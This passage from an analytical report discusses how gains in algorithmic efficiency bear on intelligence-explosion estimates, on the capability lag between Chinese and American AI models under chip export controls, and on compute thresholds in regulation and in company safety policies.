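METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, efficiency gains must account for all of it. Suppose a developer's effective compute had been growing 25-fold a year, with physical compute and efficiency each contributing a factor of 5. Scores that rise 1.9 times as fast correspond to growth of about 450-fold (25 to the power 1.9). If physical compute still grows fivefold, efficiency would have to improve 90-fold a year. With the lower estimate of 1.4, it would have to improve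 18-fold. A figure as high as 90 may reflect Anthropic's methods, but it is equally a reason to doubt that scores still rise in a straight line with log compute.

### Whether AI research could feed on itself

Estimates of efficiency growth matter most in arguments about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates without more chips. Many models of this process turn on a single number, which Davidson defines as

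r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research that the same chips can do. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each takes about 21% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer, so progress keeps slowing.

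Because the threshold is r = 1, a modest error in measured efficiency can reverse the prediction. Davidson's two methods gave different gains for the same hypothetical pair of recipes, 3.3 at full size and 2.5 on the older budget. If research inputs tripled over that year, r would be 1.1 using the first gain and 0.83 using the second.

The bias arises because the compute a design saves can depend on the scale of training. Davidson gives the example of a design that saves 10% of compute at 1e20 FLOP but cuts it by a factor of 4 at 1e25. A company that discovers the design when training runs use 1e22 FLOP, and then scales up to 1e25, records a gain of 4. Most of that gain came from the scaling, which couldn't happen during an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If the advantage rose smoothly between Davidson's two points, it would have been about 1.8 at the time of discovery.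 Using 4 in the numerator of r therefore makes an explosion look more likely than it is.

Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small in practice. He guesses that AI companies compare recipes every few months, when compute has grown by much less than a thousandfold. A rough calculation supports him, even assuming that a year's improvements were as scale-dependent as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which is probably far too pessimistic. If training compute tripled over the year, a single comparison at the end would overstate the gain by a factor of about 1.5. Four quarterly comparisons, each covering a quarter of the improvements, would overstate it by a factor of about 1.1 in total.

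The bias is much larger in estimates that span many years. Most of the long-run gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated depends on scale, and physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Calculating r from such a long-run figure therefore counts much of the benefit of that growth as software progress. Leaving the compute used for experiments out of the denominator would also raise r if that compute was growing faster than the other inputs, because it would understate how fast the inputs grew.

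The companies would have to provide the short-interval comparisons Davidson has in mind. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress during its assessment, but Anthropic redacted them.

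## Use in export policy and compute thresholds

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese developers keep releasing models only months behind the American leaders. If those developers have perhaps a tenth of the compute, such a small gap could mean that the controls have failed, or it could be roughly what working controls would produce. A compute multiplier helps distinguish these explanations because it expresses the performance gap in the same unit as the gap in chips.

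The figure of a tenth is rough, and it describes countries rather than individual models. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or about 7 to 1. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025. That ratio is only about 3 to 1, but it counts weak and strong chips equally. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) adds that Chinese companies can legally rent American chips through cloud services, so they can use more compute than they own.

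Figures for single companies are more relevant to individual models. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

### How far behind the models are

Evaluators usually measure a capability lag by finding an earlier leading model that performs about as well as the new one and counting the months between their releases. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. In July, CAISI matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with an American model about six months older.

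Other studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models lagged in cybersecurity by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity scale, scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

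*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest recent lag. It used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another combined score, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

| Source | Date (2026) | Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models since January | ECI | 4 months (average) |
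| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 months |

The rows cover different models and tests, so the last column doesn't establish that the gap has closed from eight months to three. The choice of tests alone can matter a great deal, as it did for V4 Pro, which was only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. The kind of task matters too, since GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on AISI's simulated networks, where an attack can take 32 steps, than on short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill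 or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. Raschka uses the date the weights were released and gets a lag of 64 days. Using the earlier date would give 52. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, though neither Kimi nor the model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

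Rankings can differ even between two indexes from the same company, Artificial Analysis. Kimi matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Willison (2026) reported in October, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Kimi scored 55 to Fable 5.1's 53 on the other index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka avoided that index because its tests change between versions. But when an index keeps the same tests for years, strong models eventually all score near 100%. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, instead judges the models of 2023 on benchmarks that were hard for leading models at that time.

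Comparing open with closed models is different from comparing China with the United States. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi. Export controls don't limit Amazon's chip purchases, so they can't explain its lag. All these figures also leave out unreleased models, so they measure the gap between public products, which may be smaller than the gap between laboratories.

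### Converting months into compute

A lag can be converted into a compute multiplier if we know how fast the frontier advances and how much compute each unit of capability is worth:

compute multiplier = exp(g × t / k)

Here t is the lag in years, g is the yearly rise in the best capability score, and k is the slope. With Ho and colleagues' estimates of 0.55 for g and 0.168 for k, V4 Pro's eight-month lag corresponds to exp(0.55 × 0.667 / 0.168), or about 9 times the compute.

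The table repeats the calculation for other lags and slopes. The last column combines the average slope with the faster trend since April 2024, which is 0.689 units a year.

| Lag | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| 8 months | 6.3 | 8.9 | 21 | 15 |

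These numbers are only an illustration, because the calculation mixes two scales. CAISI measured the eight months with its own tests and formula, while g and k come from the capability score that Ho and colleagues built from other benchmarks. The conversion assumes that eight months of progress on one scale is equivalent to eight months on the other.

For V4 Pro we can avoid the problem by using the ECI throughout. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at about the same time, and it scored 9.4 points higher. At 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to 7 to 11 times the compute, which agrees well with the factor of 9 from the mixed calculation.

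The two estimates agree less well for the average open model. Epoch AI's 8-point gap converts to 5 to 7 times the compute, but the corresponding four-month lag converts to only 3 to 4 times. One likely reason is that the frontier advances in jumps. If the best closed score rises from 150 to 154, an open model that later scores 151 gets the same lag as one that scores 154, because the same closed model was the first to reach both levels. A gap in points doesn't have this problem, so it is the better figure to convert when one is available.

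Running the formula backwards gives the lag that a shortage of compute should cause. If two developers have equally good recipes and one trains with R times as much compute, the other should trail by

t = k × ln(R) / g

For R = 10, this comes to 8.4 months, or between 6 and 10 months across the three slopes. An eight-month lag is therefore about what one should expect if a tenfold shortage of chips matters as much as the scaling curves imply, so it isn't evidence that the shortage doesn't matter.

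The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute advantage, so large changes in compute have small effects on it. Cutting the American advantage from tenfold to fivefold would shorten the expected lag by only two and a half months, and raising it to twentyfold would lengthen the lag by the same amount. A three-month lag is harder to reconcile with a tenfold disadvantage in training compute. It suggests that the follower used much more than a tenth of the leader's compute for that model, had better methods, or learned from the leader's models.

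### Whether a small gap means the controls failed

Critics of the controls think Chinese models remain close either because China is getting enough chips anyway or because clever methods are taking the place of chips. According to McGuire, the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip partly because it was concerned that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, which would make the controls less effective. CSIS expects China to look for algorithms that need so little compute that chip controls matter less.

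There is good evidence that chips have got past the export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Taiwan's TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough to match the computing power of roughly a million Nvidia H100s. Nvidia also modified its chips to fit under the limits of the 2022 rules, and RAND credits those chips with enabling DeepSeek's rise. But this is evidence that the controls were poorly enforced, not that chips are unimportant. If DeepSeek kept up because it obtained restricted or nearly restricted chips, its success suggests that compute matters.

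RAND mainly argues that export controls limit a country's total capacity much more than they limit any single model. It compares chips to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many units or try as many new designs. Similarly, China can concentrate its chips on a few important training runs, but it has less compute left for experiments, rival developers and serving customers. RAND regards the ability to run AI across the whole economy as the larger American advantage.

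This explains how export controls can be effective even when the performance gap is small. It also makes the claim hard to refute with benchmark scores, since RAND predicted in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year. The lags measured since then suggest that matching them has been harder than RAND expected.

CSIS disagrees about which total matters, arguing that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to compete, and that China could already match the roughly 100,000-chip clusters behind the largest American training runs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar calculation for a scenario in which China pools its chips. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%. If one Chinese project used 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company had 15% to 20%, the American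 company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much, which is a lead of about two months under the formula above. The group's own scenario has China three to six months behind.

RAND and CSIS think export controls could have more effect later, as training runs grow. CSIS reasons that a country can assemble 100,000 chips from stockpiles, smuggling and domestic production, but that a training run in 2030 may need millions. The AI Futures Project instead expects that, if enforcement stays weak, a slight American lead in 2027 will shrink to almost nothing by 2030. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) argues that Chinese companies can still train leading models under the controls, but at a considerably higher cost that will put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

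McGuire uses chip production, not model scores, to argue that the controls work. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, its output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. He also points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. By his figures, exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

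The administration's January 2026 rules let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. Phillips-Robins and Tan consider this too generous. They would match the quality of exported chips to the best China can mass-produce, and cap the quantity so that the United States keeps an advantage of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1. Either policy would need a reliable count of China's chips, but estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone ranged from 200,000 to 800,000.

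Because capability grows with the logarithm of compute, a large change in compute can have a small effect on performance. If chip exports cut the American compute advantage from tenfold to fivefold and Chinese developers doubled the compute in their training runs, their models might gain two and a half months of progress. But most of the policy's effect would not show up in the performance gap, because China could also run twice as many copies of each model and twice as many experiments.

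### Whether efficiency can make up for chips

An innovation that makes everyone's training five times as efficient leaves the compute multiplier between two developers unchanged, because the multiplier depends only on the ratio of their efficiencies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from an innovation. Amodei had argued in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's breakthrough, that companies spend the savings from better methods on training more capable models, so an efficiency gain makes chips more valuable to whoever has the most of them.

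Efficiency therefore helps a compute-poor developer catch up only if it gains more than its rivals. Epoch AI considers three ways this could happen, the first of which is innovating faster. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to save compute and to try risky ideas that would be too expensive to test in a giant training run. But testing new methods takes compute, leading companies can pay more for talent, and some innovations save more compute as training runs grow. Epoch AI thinks compute-rich developers probably have the advantage.

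A developer can also copy other developers' methods, because researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. The AI Futures Project expects such leaks to keep methods similar everywhere, which would leave compute as the deciding factor. Leaders can also copy followers, and copying takes time. Epoch AI gives the example of a new training run that takes three months. At the pace in the table above, a leader's effective compute grows 2.3-fold in that time.

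The third way, distillation, is more one-sided because the weaker developer learns from the stronger one's models. Epoch AI guesses that it could make a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it. If distillation cut the gap by a factor of three, the remaining 3.3-fold gap would correspond to a lag of about four and a half months. That is close to the average lag Epoch AI measured for open models, but other combinations of compute and efficiency would fit equally well. The benefit depends on access, since a leading company could keep its strongest models to itself or sell them only to selected customers.

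### Claims that a multiplier can test

If analysts know the physical compute used to train a model, they can use a multiplier to test claims about how efficiently the developer trained it. The table uses estimates that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 147.4 |
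| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8e24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9e24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | 148.2 |

GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but its 1.8-point lead corresponds to only about 1.5 times the compute. Moonshot therefore seems to have used its compute seven or eight times as efficiently as OpenAI. It also had almost six months longer. That extra time accounts for a factor of 2.3 if methods at the frontier improve sixfold a year, or 3.7 if followers improve 16-fold a year. Moonshot's remaining advantage is only two- or threefold, and distillation might explain all of it.

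Even that smaller advantage is uncertain, because Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 "speculative". If the estimate is three times too high, there is no advantage.

Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison, since their developers released them within two weeks of each other and used almost the same compute. Alibaba's model scored 5 points higher, which implies that its recipe was about three times as efficient. However, the two models' 90% intervals overlap, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model that anyone can download. These examples are strong evidence against the idea that Chinese developers are inefficient, but weaker evidence that they are ahead in methods. Plentiful chips don't guarantee a good result, since xAI used about a hundred times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B and scored less than 2 points higher.

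Multipliers estimated at different dates could also help test whether the gap is growing. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said it may be widening. Epoch AI's two estimates for open models, 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in May 2026, correspond to multipliers of 4 to 6 and 5 to 7. These ranges overlap too much to confirm a change. AISI's cybersecurity results suggest the gap is narrowing, but AISI warns that they can't be used to predict whether open models will match the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

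A multiplier can't show what Chinese developers would have achieved without export controls. That requires estimating how many more chips they would have bought and how they would have used them. A multiplier also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on the number of chips and the compute each copy needs. The cost of running a model can vary enormously. AISI estimates that a long hacking attempt on a simulated network costs about $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. V4 Pro got less far on the network, and price isn't a measure of compute, but a model that needs less compute to run can partly offset a shortage of chips.

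### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Both thresholds count physical compute, so neither adjusts for better methods.

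As training becomes more efficient, models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more capable. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 1e25 FLOP in 2026 is as capable as one that would have taken 3.6e26 FLOP with 2024 methods. Likewise, if the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, a capability that took 1e25 FLOP in 2024 takes about 6e23 FLOP in 2025, far below a threshold of 1e25.

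Compute thresholds already cover some models while missing more capable ones. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, even though Kimi scores 22 points higher, a difference equivalent to roughly 100 to 260 times the compute. Grok 4 scores slightly lower than Kimi but is above both the EU and California thresholds. GPT-5 would have to be reported as a large model in Europe, but if the speculative estimate of its compute is right, it is below California's threshold.

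The AI Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and to classify a model below it as posing systemic risk. But lowering the threshold is only a partial solution. To keep pace with a 16-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, the EU would have had to lower it to about 4e22 FLOP after two years, which would cover many small models that pose little danger.

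A threshold in effective compute would follow capability more closely, but it would be much harder to apply. A developer can calculate the physical compute of a training run before starting it. Effective compute depends on the finished model's performance and on the choice of tests and reference family. The three Llama families gave multipliers from 190 to 6,300 for the same pair of OpenAI models, so a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using physical compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and using other measures to decide what safeguards those models need. A first filter can tolerate considerable error, although it can't catch dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold.

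AI companies are better placed to use effective compute because they have the scaling curves for their own training recipes. Their early safety policies used it to schedule tests. OpenAI's policy triggered tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's did so at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, these intervals are about two and a half, five and six months.

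Tying tests to effective compute would automatically have made them more frequent if methods improved faster, unlike a rule based on physical compute. But the companies had to estimate their own efficiency gains, and outsiders couldn't check those estimates. OpenAI dropped its rule of testing at each twofold increase in effective compute when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses effective compute to describe the pace of progress.
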